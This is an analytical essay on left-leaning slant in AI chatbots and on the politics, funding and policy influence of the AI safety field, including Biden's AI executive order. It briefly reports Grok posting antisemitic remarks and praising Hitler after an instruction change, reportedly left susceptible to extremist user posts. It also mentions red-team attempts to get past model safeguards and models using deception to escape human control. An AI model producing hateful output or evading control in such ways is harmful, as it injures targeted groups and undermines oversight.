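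Much of the later training relies on human ratings. People compare pairs of answers, and a second program, called a reward model, learns to predict which one they will prefer. The company then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Fulay and colleagues tested three publicly available reward models on 13,855 pairs of statements, each pair giving a left-leaning and a right-leaning view of the same topic. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The raters' politics or a preference for a gentle, inclusive tone that Americans associate with the left could explain this.

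The same researchers then tried to remove the influence of personal taste by training new reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones, using everyday facts, school science and material from Wikipedia. Very little of this was political, and they removed the political content they found. They used four collections of facts and three sizes of model, and in eleven of the twelve combinations the reward models still scored left-leaning statements higher.

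The details of this result don't fit very well with the conclusion some progressives would draw from it, that the truth leans left. The tilt was strongest on labour unions, where people disagree about values at least as much as facts, and the models leaned right on taxes and the death penalty. Perhaps the models had learned to associate left-leaning statements with the kind of writing that tends to be accurate. The researchers found that simple word patterns mostly could not explain the tilt, so its origin is still unknown.

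Companies also write guidelines for their models, and in the published ones they ask for neutrality. Since early 2024 Anthropic has trained Claude on traits that include answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. Blaze Media's *Surprise! These top AI bots are politically left wing*, a conservative account of compass results from 2026, blames leftist companies with leftist employees and points to political donations by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Donations don't show how anyone trained a model. A more modest version of the complaint is quite plausible, though, because staff who mostly share an outlook may overlook slanted results, as Google's may have done with Gemini's pictures.

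Companies could correct a political lean in their models if they looked for it. Mind Matters (2024) reported Rozado's finding that a small amount of customised training was enough to move a model to a chosen part of the political spectrum. Companies have therefore at least partly tolerated a lean that has lasted for years.

Refusal rules produced the most embarrassing early examples of slant, but they now seem to account for little of it. In Anthropic's test, Claude refused 3–5% of political requests and Llama 4 refused 9%, the highest rate in the group. The critic of the Post's test suggests an indirect cause: companies train models hard against racist and antisemitic output, and because such writing often appears online beside ordinary support for Trump, a model may learn to avoid both. This explanation is plausible but untested. Even if it is right, the rules responsible are about hateful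 speech and are part of content moderation.

### Slant and training against dangerous uses

A direct test would be simple to design. Researchers would take two copies of a model, train one only to refuse help with weapons and cyberattacks, and compare their political slant. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

The critics have some evidence on their side. The leftward shift happens in the same stage of training in which companies teach models to refuse dangerous requests. Fulay and colleagues point out that the usual data mixes helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, so it is hard to tell which of them is responsible for the shift. AI safety researchers also helped invent training on human ratings, and they called it alignment. The claim that alignment training makes chatbots more left-wing is probably right about this method, at least as companies have used it.

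That is a different claim from saying that a rule against helping with nerve gas makes models lean left. The reward models trained on plain facts leaned left even though they had seen no examples of refusals. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all train their models to refuse help with weapons, yet on the Post's questions their models gave only left-leaning arguments 80%, 43% and less than 10% of the time, respectively. If weapons training were the main cause, the three results would probably be more alike. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the companies differ in many other ways, but it shows that a company can have strict weapons rules and a chatbot that presents both sides.

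### Two attempts to remove the slant

Phan and his colleagues tried to train the political slant out of a small Chinese model, Qwen3-14B. They rewarded it for answers that were helpful and also fell midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample answer. Both rewards were needed because a model rewarded only for balance learns to hedge everything, while one rewarded only for helpfulness argues whatever the user wants. After training on about 1,000 prompts, the model's score for consistent tone rose from 21% to 62%, higher than that of any commercial model they tested. However, the midpoint depends on the sample answers, which another AI wrote, so a lopsided pair would pull the model off centre.

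Musk's company xAI took a cruder approach with Grok. Musk had indicated that he wanted the chatbot to be less "politically correct", and on 4 July 2025 he announced that it had improved significantly (Ha, 2025, *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist & antisemitic posts*). That weekend xAI added a line to Grok's standing instructions telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims "as long as they are well substantiated" (Michigan Public, 2025, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*). On 8 July Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the line the same day.

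xAI gave a somewhat different account when it apologized a few days later. It blamed an update on the night of 7 July that accidentally restored a set of old instructions and stayed active for 16 hours. xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model, according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* added xAI's explanation that the old code had left Grok susceptible to posts by X users, including extremist ones.

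xAI had an obvious interest in blaming a stray update rather than its owner's wishes. Both accounts, however, trace the outburst to instructions and not to retraining, and a few sentences of instructions can change a chatbot's behaviour overnight. The new line also asked for well-substantiated claims, which praise of Hitler plainly isn't, so its authors got something they had not asked for. None of this involved rules about weapons. What failed was Grok's restraint about hateful speech, and it failed just after the company had told it to worry less about giving offence.

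Grok did eventually move to the right. In the 2026 compass results that Blaze Media reported, its recent versions were the only mainstream models at or right of the centre, with Grok 4.3 the furthest right. But when Phan and his colleagues ran Anthropic's paired prompts on Grok 4.3, it passed only 53% of them, the lowest score of any model they listed. One side got the better answer in nearly half of the pairs, but the test doesn't measure which side Grok favoured.

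## Who funds and staffs AI safety in Washington, and which party they support

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is a leading funder of AI safety and one of the Democratic Party's biggest donors. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, supply most of the money behind Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Surveys suggest that most people who work on AI safety also lean left. But the same network placed staff with Republican senators, and by 2026 AI safety groups were spending millions of dollars to elect Republicans.

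### Fellows in Congress

In October 2023, Politico's article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that brings people with technical knowledge into government, placed the fellows. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first group. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay such salaries, and older programmes such as TechCongress also fund fellows in Congress.

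Horizon fellows worked for both parties. Senators Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds and Todd Young, both Republicans, helped Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic leader of the Senate, lead its work on AI legislation. Each of the three had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow worked for the House Science Committee, which had a Republican chairman. Open Philanthropy was evidently paying for expertise, and perhaps influence, wherever Congress was going to write AI rules.

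A more serious complaint concerns conflicts of interest. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, were proposing to require companies to get a licence to work on advanced AI. Blumenthal's Horizon fellow had come straight from OpenAI, whose chief executive had asked Congress for licensing. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have an interest.

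Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the programme pursued no particular policy and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. His account is somewhat at odds with an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said that the fellowship would consider people who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophes, though it also said that the programme valued ideological diversity. The Senate offices that replied to Politico said that senators and senior aides made the decisions, but any office would be expected to say this. Nobody has shown that a fellow wrote a provision on a funder's instructions.

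### RAND, Anthropic and the AI Safety Institute

Much larger sums went to think tanks. Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology $55 million before the center opened in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. In spring 2023 it gave the old and influential RAND Corporation $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million to study biosecurity.

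RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both grants as he saw fit. He had been the Georgetown centre's founding director and had then worked on technology policy in the Biden White House. In September 2023 he also became one of five members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to help keep the company to its mission. The head of a think tank that had received Open Philanthropy money was therefore recommending licences for advanced AI while overseeing a company that might benefit from them. In April 2023 a RAND colleague, Jeff Alstott, sent round a detailed licensing plan and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff members of both parties.

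These ties look bad, and Matheny's critics were right to ask about them. RAND said that he had no financial interest in Anthropic and that its rules stop funders from influencing its analysis. But a funder can still shape policy debate by choosing which subjects a think tank studies, without dictating its findings. Washington heard a great deal about AI catastrophe in 2023 partly because Moskovitz had paid people to think about it. Funding also partly explains the attention given to most other subjects that think tanks study.

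The network also had ties to the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the Biden administration was setting up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST planned to give institute-related research grants to two outside groups, reportedly including RAND, whose staff had helped draft Biden's AI order. In spring 2024 the institute made Paul Christiano its head of AI safety. *Biden’s AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation*, a conservative essay in The Federalist, called his appointment part of an "infiltration" by effective altruists. It also alleged "pay for play", because Moskovitz had met Biden after spending more than $50 million to elect him.

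Christiano believes that AI could well destroy humanity, so the institute's choice of him was some evidence of its priorities. He was also well qualified, having helped invent the method of training chatbots on human ratings. A meeting shows that a donor had access to the president, but The Federalist's writer offered no evidence that the donations bought Christiano's job or any line of the order.

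### Critics on the left and in both parties

In December 2023 six members of the House Science Committee, including its Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, wrote to NIST about the planned grants. According to Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* (2023), committee staff had learned on 2 November that NIST meant to choose two groups without apparent competition. NIST then failed to mention the plan at a public meeting and at a briefing for Congress.

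The lawmakers also doubted the quality of the research, writing that AI safety groups often hid behind secrecy and gave no evidence for their claims. They cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons that had not been peer reviewed. These complaints were about procedure and science, so Lofgren, a Democrat, and Lucas, a Republican, could both sign them. NIST replied that it had made no decision and was looking into a competitive process.

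Many of the network's harshest critics were progressives. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction". Deborah Raji, who studies how AI harms marginalised groups, feared this focus would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and privacy. Both thought licensing would protect the leading companies from competitors, a suspicion Andreessen shares. Open Philanthropy's spokesman answered that the rules would burden only companies rich enough to build dangerous systems, not start-ups.

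Another Politico feature, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, found similar hostility among Democrats in Congress. Senator Cory Booker said this was not a field that "often selects for diversity of America". Representative Ted Lieu wondered why tech-funded groups never asked him to regulate facial recognition. The network's warmest defender was Samuel Hammond, an economist at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation. He said people who accused it of distracting Congress were "full of it" and complained that billions of dollars had gone into "woke" politics.

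According to The Federalist's essay, effective altruists brought together a coalition of left-wing groups inside the Biden administration. Members of a coalition can dislike each other, but it is strange to describe AI safety as a branch of progressive politics when progressives who worked on AI spent 2023 trying to get Washington to stop listening to its advocates.

### Who gives to which party

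The political donations of AI safety's funders are much more one-sided than the placement of its fellows. InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that tracks donors, reports that Moskovitz gave about $18.5 million to political groups in 2016 and Tuna gave $7.9 million. Tuna's largest gifts went to groups such as the League of Conservation Voters and MoveOn. The encyclopaedia article *Dustin Moskovitz* lists $24 million from him to support Biden in 2020 and $10 million to support Kamala Harris in 2024. It also lists tens of millions of dollars in the name of his software company, Asana. The Capital Research Center, another conservative group, put his gifts to Democratic-aligned committees at more than $74 million by 2022.

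Most of this money had no visible connection with AI. Moskovitz appears to be a committed Democrat who fears advanced AI for separate reasons. His party loyalty is still more relevant than it would be if he were funding cancer research, because AI policy is much more a matter for politicians than cancer is. People who depend on his grants also have some reason not to annoy him, and Republicans can reasonably take that into account.

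Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was the other famous political donor from effective altruism until FTX collapsed in November 2022. Most of what he gave under his own name went to Democrats. After the collapse he told the interviewer Tiffany Fong that he had secretly given about as much to Republicans. A jury later convicted him of fraud, so his claim is unreliable on its own, but prosecutors also accused him of giving to both parties through colleagues. One colleague who had donated heavily to Republicans, Ryan Salame, pleaded guilty to a campaign finance offence. Bankman-Fried wanted political allies on cryptocurrency rules, so his donations are weak evidence that AI safety leans toward either party.

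Staff at AI companies also favour Democrats. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service, added up donations in federal records for April to June 2026 and found that employees of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI had given $2.02 million to Democrats and $274,000 to Republicans. The Western Journal's *OpenAI Employees Dropped More Than $296K on Democrats While Republicans Got Nothing* carried the results. Anthropic's staff gave 68.8% of their donations to Democrats and 12.9% to Republicans, Google's gave 72.4% to Democrats and 1.8% to Republicans, and OpenAI's gave everything to Democrats.

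Two gifts make up a large part of the Democratic total. An Anthropic researcher gave $500,000, and someone at OpenAI gave $200,000, to a group backing Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had championed an AI safety law and was running for Congress. The Daily Caller News Foundation's count also cannot have included all the money Anthropic's staff gave to Public First, a committee that supports candidates of both parties, because five employees gave the committee about $2.2 million that June, more than the total the foundation attributed to Anthropic.

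Technology workers in general are mostly Democrats, so these figures should be compared with those for the rest of the industry. In *Big Tech Moves (Slightly) to the Right*, Pardes and Burke reported that employees of Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta sent 15% of their donations to Republicans in an earlier midterm cycle, apparently 2022. Anthropic, the large AI company most closely associated with AI safety, is close to that at 12.9%. Because nearly all of the industry leans Democratic, the lean among people in AI safety probably has more to do with where the field recruits than with what its members believe about AI.

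Donors also seem to choose candidates based on their AI policies. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 direct donations from Anthropic's employees, worth more than $880,000, by the end of March 2026. (Transformer discloses in the article that Coefficient Giving is its main donor.) The top recipients were Bores and Scott Wiener, who led the passage of California's AI safety law. Both are Democrats, but thousands of other Democratic candidates received none of these donations.

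Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, found that 16 OpenAI employees had given $86,000 directly to Bores. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, put $25 million into a group that spent millions of dollars opposing Bores. The Brockmans gave another $25 million to MAGA Inc., which supports Trump, nearly a quarter of what it raised in the second half of 2025 (Schouten, 2026, *Trump's super PAC builds a nearly $300 million cash stockpile*).

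### What people in the field say about their politics

Donations show the politics only of people who donate, but surveys that cover more people are also lopsided. In the 2024 survey of about 2,000 effective altruists, 70% leaned left, 4.5% leaned right, 12% put themselves in the centre and 7% were libertarians. In YouGov's *Political Viewpoint* survey of 3,288 American adults in late 2024, about 26% placed themselves on the left and 34% on the right. The comparison is rough because many effective altruists are not American and nobody knows how well the effective altruist survey represents the movement, but the gap is far too large for these problems to explain.

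For *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, who do the field's technical work. About 55% called themselves progressive to some extent, and four people called themselves conservative. Berg and his colleagues found nearly all respondents by posting on one online forum, LessWrong, so they may have missed researchers who avoid it. They warned that the lack of conservatives could cause the same problems it has caused in universities, especially as the field does more political advocacy.

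LessWrong is the main forum of the rationalists, a community that tries to reason more accurately and took up the danger of AI early. *2023 Survey Results* (Screwtape, 2024) reports 558 responses to the site's own survey. Of those who answered a question about which political label they most identified with, 32% chose liberal, 25% libertarian, 22% social democrat and 2% conservative. The near absence of conservatives fits the critics' account very well, though the number of libertarians is hard to square with Sacks's picture of a power grab by the bureaucratic state.

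None of these surveys covered the people who lobby Congress, who may be more varied. But the surveys do support a modest version of the complaint. A field with almost no conservatives will tend to misjudge what conservatives find threatening, and will have few people whom a Republican office would naturally trust.

### Republicans in AI safety

There are some exceptions, a few of them important. Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, leads Public First Action with Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, the Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, runs the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group. AnthroPAC, a committee funded by Anthropic's employees, gave 55% of its contributions in the second quarter of 2026 to Republicans.

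Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown and his wife, Michelle Valentine, have privately told people that they are allies of the Republican Party, according to Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic's Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand*. Valentine made more than half a dozen maximum-size donations to Republicans in April 2026. Shultz found three earlier donations by Brown, all to Democrats, beginning with $35 for Bernie Sanders in 2016. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Trump administration that April, so Shultz reasonably suspects that the couple changed sides for convenience. Republicans can probably learn little from the change about what AI safety people believe.

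Elon Musk is the biggest exception. A foundation he financed helped fund the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI. By October 2026, he had given at least $276 million since July to help Republicans in the midterms, more than twice what Moskovitz and Tuna appear to have given to Democrats in the three presidential elections from 2016 to 2024. Nobody concludes from Musk's donations that the institute is a Republican front, and Moskovitz's donations are no better as evidence of the purpose of his AI grants, although Moskovitz has funded much more of the field.

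### The super PACs of 2026

By 2026 both sides of the AI debate were spending openly on elections, mainly through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. The larger network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 and favors light regulation under a single national law. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and the Brockmans gave another $25 million, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which compiles federal filings. The network's spokesman said it opposed ceding America's technological future to "extreme ideological gatekeepers", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

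Public First, the rival network, wants stronger rules. Its parent, the nonprofit Public First Action, had raised $80 million by September 2026, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The nonprofit does not have to name its other donors. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic stipulated its money could not go towards elections. That restriction has limited effect, because a gift that pays for a group's other work frees up money for campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to the network's main super PAC.

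Leading the Future and Public First each have one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Leading the Future has Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans, and it sent $10 million to each in one quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Public First has Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats and Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans. The split lets a network tell each party's voters what they like to hear. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) found that Leading the Future's network praised a Democrat in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA" and a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior".

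Citation Needed's counts for Leading the Future run to late November. Its counts for the rival group Public First, given in *Public First*, end in late October, so they miss that group's last two weeks.

| Spending | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| For Democrats | $10.3 million | $15.6 million |
| Against Democrats | $8.2 million | none |
| For Republicans | $18.8 million | $6.5 million |
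| Against Republicans | none | $0.8 million |

The table supports the charge less than it first appears to, because a single contest accounts for most of the difference between the two sides. The AI safety network put about two-thirds of its money behind Democrats, while its opponents favoured Republicans. But Public First spent $13.2 million supporting Bores in a Democratic primary in New York, and all $8.2 million that Leading the Future spent against Democrats went towards defeating him. He lost, and the district was going to elect a Democrat whichever side won.

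Excluding that race, Public First spent about $2.4 million for Democrats and $6.5 million for Republicans, while Leading the Future spent $10.3 million for Democrats and $18.8 million for Republicans. Both networks favoured Republicans, and Public First spent a larger share on them. Most of Public First's spending against Republicans went on opposing one candidate in a Florida district where it supported another Republican, Scott Singer.

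Public First had a practical reason to spend money electing Republicans. They controlled Congress and the White House, and any group that wants a law has to win over the people who can pass it. The spending is therefore better evidence of the group's strategy than of its donors' sympathies. But a group that existed to help the Democratic Party would probably not have spent millions of dollars electing Republicans in a year when control of the House was at stake.

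Anthropic is the biggest known backer of AI safety in elections, and critics suspect that it wants rules that would suit its own business. But most of the AI industry's political money came from other companies. According to Citation Needed's *Companies*, 18 AI-related companies accounted for $199 million in political giving by July 2026. Andreessen Horowitz was responsible for 47% of this, OpenAI for 25% and Anthropic for 10%. OpenAI's president has spent a great deal of money opposing AI safety rules, which counts against the view that they serve large AI companies in general.

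Some of the other money that trackers label "pro-safety" is partisan. The super PAC Tomorrow Together targeted six candidates in the general election, all Republicans. Gage reports that one of its two leaders is Rob Flaherty, the former Biden official who pressed Facebook in 2021 to take down a Tucker Carlson video. She classes the group as populist, because its complaint is about who controls AI, and distinguishes it from the people who fear a catastrophe. A Republican congressman who saw Flaherty's name on a "pro-safety" campaign against his colleagues could easily miss that distinction.

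## Biden's AI order and the censorship charge in Congress, 2023 to 2024

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, gave Republicans in Congress their best evidence that AI safety and progressive politics went together. It directed federal agencies both to assess whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon and to advance equity. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), runs to 36 pages and also covers visas, collective bargaining and computer chips. Section 4 contains most of its AI safety provisions, and section 7 contains most of those on civil rights.

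### What section 4 required

The main duty on AI companies was to report to the government. Section 4.2 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence. The section required the Commerce Department to make companies report their plans to train very powerful models, the steps they took to protect those models from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do something harmful.

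The order called these models "dual-use foundation models". It defined them as broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, for example by helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, or using deception to escape human control. This is AI safety in the narrow sense, and the definition contains nothing about bias or opinion.

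Until the department chose a better test, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ mathematical operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data. The month before Biden signed the order, a RAND scientist told senators that 10²⁶ operations was several times more than anyone had yet used to build an AI system. Owners of computing clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report them. Such a cluster, running at full speed, would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

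Section 4.2 did not give any official the power to stop a company from training or releasing a model. But the Commerce Department could change the thresholds, and other clauses called for agencies to recommend further regulation, so critics could reasonably see the reports as a first step.

The order's provisions on biological risk dealt mostly with DNA. Laboratories can buy made-to-order genetic material, and a terrorist with good instructions from an AI might try to do the same. Section 4.4 required the White House science office to write a framework encouraging sellers to check customers and the sequences they ordered. Scientists with federal grants would then have to buy from sellers who followed it.

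Section 4.5 of Biden's order covered synthetic content, meaning text, images and sound that AI has made or heavily altered. The Commerce Department had to report on ways to label and detect it, and on ways to stop AI from producing sexual images of children. Federal agencies would then get guidance on labelling, so that people could tell whether an official video was genuine. The section did not require private citizens or social media platforms to label anything.

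### Equity in the same document

Section 7 of the order required the attorney general to report on the use of AI in sentencing, parole and predictive policing. The Labor Department had to advise federal contractors on avoiding discrimination when hiring with AI, and the housing department had to explain how tenant-screening software could break fair housing law. The order also encouraged two financial regulators to make lenders check their models for "bias or disparities affecting protected groups".

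Much of this only applied existing law to new software, and a conservative can want a landlord's program to obey the Fair Housing Act. But "disparities" is a broader term than discrimination. A lending model that does not use race may still turn down one group more often than another because their average incomes differ, and many conservatives deny that this is unfair in itself. The order also directed the health department to plan how to check whether algorithms in benefit programmes "achieve equitable and just outcomes", and it listed an earlier Biden order on racial equity among the foundations of his AI policy.

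Republicans said in their 2024 platform that Biden's order imposed radical left-wing ideas on AI, but they did not specify which ones. Perkins Coie, a law firm, thought they meant NIST's guidance against biased models. NIST was to write most of the technical standards, but the clauses in section 4 that give it its tasks do not mention race or bias. The complaint fits section 7 much better. "Radical" is an exaggeration for a set of reports and guidance documents, but "left-wing" fairly describes some of them.

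The two halves of the order came from rival camps. Its civil rights policy built on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which one of AI safety's progressive critics had co-written. But Congress does not vote on executive orders, so a Republican who liked section 4 and disliked section 7 had no chance to support only one of them. The administration also promoted them together. A year later, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) listed managing safety risks, advancing equity and standing up for workers as achievements of a single programme.

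Vice President Kamala Harris went further and applied the language of existential risk to harms such as faulty algorithms and disinformation. In a speech in London on 1 November 2023, the day before she joined other leaders at Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, she asked whether a faulty algorithm that threw an old man off his health plan was not existential for him, and whether a flood of AI-made disinformation was not existential for democracy. She argued that AI safety had to cover threats to humanity as a whole and also "threats to individuals, communities, to our institutions, and to our most vulnerable populations".

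Harris made a serious moral point, that a harm can ruin someone's life without ending the world. But she made it by changing the meaning of "existential", which people were using to refer to human extinction. Conservatives who already distrusted the word "safety" would have noticed the change. The next day, at Bletchley, she told reporters that misinformation and disinformation were among the greatest threats to democracy.

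NIST's guidance also mixed the two kinds of risk. Its profile of generative AI, published in July 2024, listed twelve risks for companies to manage voluntarily, including help with chemical and biological weapons, harmful bias, damage to the environment and threats to "information integrity". The Commerce Department said in its announcement that the risks included the production of "mis- and disinformation or hate speech and other harmful content".

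### The AI Safety Institute

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute the same week as the order. The order did not create the institute, but the department gave it much of the testing and guidance work that section 4 called for. Its planned tasks went beyond catastrophic risks and included standards for authenticating AI-generated content. Congress had not established it by law, and it had no power to regulate.

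In its essay attacking Paul Christiano's appointment, The Federalist accused Biden of "weaponizing" a previously neutral agency. The institute's dealings with companies were rather mild, however. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release so that it could test them and suggest improvements. The agreements were voluntary, and the institute could not delay a release.

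That November the institute published its first such results, from tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it ran with its British counterpart. The testers examined the model's abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and tried to get around its safeguards, but did not test its political opinions. This is good evidence of what the institute did in its first year, though its superiors could have changed its direction at any time because it was a voluntary body with no founding law.

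### The charge in Congress

Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, made the fullest case against the order. In a committee letter to the National Science Foundation on 1 July 2024, he first questioned who had carried it out, noting that agencies had met all its 180-day deadlines after hiring only 150 people for AI jobs. He suspected that outsiders had done the work under a 1970 law that lets universities and nonprofits lend employees to the government. He named Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as billionaires who paid for such staff, and concluded that large AI companies were in effect shaping policy from the inside.

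Cruz's examples included Christiano, who had run a team at OpenAI, and a National Security Council official who had spent five years at Google DeepMind. He was right to ask who paid these people and to complain that agencies did not have to report such staff loans centrally. However, many of the people a government could hire for their understanding of advanced AI have worked for a few companies. Cruz also treated a rich investor's grants as a company's lobbying, and he identified no provision that any of the borrowed staff had changed to favour a company.

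Later documents support part of his complaint. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that Jason Matheny, while in the Biden White House, used the 1970 law to bring in Ben Buchanan from Matheny's old Georgetown centre, which Open Philanthropy funded. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan and the government reimbursed it every month, so in his case taxpayers paid. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

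Buchanan's best-known work was helping to design limits on selling advanced chips to China. Anthropic supported the limits, so the Examiner saw a possible conflict of interest. But keeping powerful technology away from the Chinese Communist Party is not really a left-wing cause. The newspaper also acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them, so a shared opinion does not show that anyone was taking orders.

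In the same July letter, Cruz called "algorithmic discrimination" an alarmist phrase meant to justify policing and potentially censoring AI algorithms. He expanded on this in a Senate Commerce Committee letter of 13 September to Matheny at RAND. He argued that the administration had censored social media on the pretext of preventing vague harms, regretted not regulating the platforms when they were young, and now had the chance to regulate AI early. He wrote that section 4 of the order contained a plan to control speech and that the order would let the government determine "what content Americans can see and share".

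In *Censorship's Next Frontier*, a report of 18 December 2024, the House Judiciary Committee's Republican majority described two kinds of AI censorship. A government can control what AI models produce, or it can use AI to find and suppress what people post.

The evidence for the second kind was fairly strong, since the National Science Foundation had funded university teams to build tools for spotting misinformation online. But those tools are better software for content moderation, so only the first kind could involve AI safety. The case for the first kind depended heavily on what section 4 meant.

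### Whether section 4 controlled speech

Section 4 did not tell people what they could post, or companies what their chatbots could say about abortion, vaccines or Donald Trump. Its reporting requirement applied only to models above a threshold that nobody had yet reached, according to the RAND scientist's testimony. Cruz therefore overstated its reach when he wrote that officials would monitor every company developing an AI model, or even considering it.

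Cruz argued more specifically that companies would have to report how well their models met NIST's "woke" safety standards. Section 4.2 of the order tied the compulsory reports to NIST's guidance on red-team testing, which clause 4.1(a)(ii) requested. Cruz himself linked that clause to a NIST draft on managing the risk that people would misuse powerful models, so on the evidence he cited, the compulsory reports depended on that draft. NIST's generative AI profile, which contained the passages on hate speech and misinformation, came from a different clause, 4.1(a)(i). The profile was voluntary, and no company had to report whether it followed it.

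Still, two phrases in the order give his argument some support. Its definition of red-teaming mentions a search for flaws "such as harmful or discriminatory outputs". And until NIST's guidance was ready, companies had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication, or the use of software "to influence real or virtual events". That last phrase is vague enough to include writing propaganda.

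A later NIST director could therefore have asked companies to measure how often a model repeated a disputed claim about vaccines, and they would have had to send in the results. Officials would still have needed to use those results to pressure the companies, much as the White House had hinted at penalties when it wanted Facebook to remove posts. Cruz's letter is more persuasive as a warning about loose drafting than as a description of what the government was doing, since he gave no example of this happening under the order.

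Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee also offered a precedent in a report on the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Congress had created the agency with bipartisan support to protect national security, but according to the report it became an unaccountable censorship agency, and lawmakers considering new AI agencies should remember this. "Censorship agency" is a partisan description, but the agency did have a team working against disinformation, which few people would have expected of a body that protects power stations and computer networks. Security mandates can expand, which is a reason to write a narrow law. An agency limited by statute to weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control would have more difficulty getting involved in elections.

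### RAND's part in the order

Cruz was right that RAND helped write section 4. According to his letter, Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed the order. A RAND spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions, while Politico reported that RAND staff had supplied substantial written drafts. In Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* (September 2025), RAND said that Matheny himself had "no role" in crafting the order but that its researchers had provided technical expertise and analysis at policymakers' request. Think tanks routinely give this kind of help, though RAND's wording is a modest description of substantial drafts.

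Cruz also claimed that the order contained all six recommendations given to Congress by Jeff Alstott, the RAND official and scientist who had told senators about the 10²⁶ threshold. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) went considerably further than Biden did.

| What Alstott recommended | What section 4 did |
|---|---|
| Owners of large computing clusters report them, secure them and check who is using them for very large training runs | Required reports on clusters; proposed checks only for foreign customers |
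| Developers of frontier models must protect them from theft, perhaps above 10²⁶ operations | Required developers to report their protections, above the same threshold |
| Independent assessors examine models before, during and after training, and unsafe models could be held back | Required companies to report their own test results; gave nobody power to hold a model back |
| Companies and government get a safe harbour for sharing safety problems | Created no safe harbour |
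| Sellers of synthetic DNA and of the machines that make it must know their customers | Encouraged DNA sellers to screen customers |
| Sellers must screen synthetic DNA above a set length | Encouraged screening, and made federally funded scientists use sellers who did it |

The identical threshold makes RAND's influence on the order hard to doubt. But the order took up five of the six subjects and weakened the recommendation on each. It also left out the strongest measure RAND's scientist asked for, which counts against the claim that RAND dictated the order.

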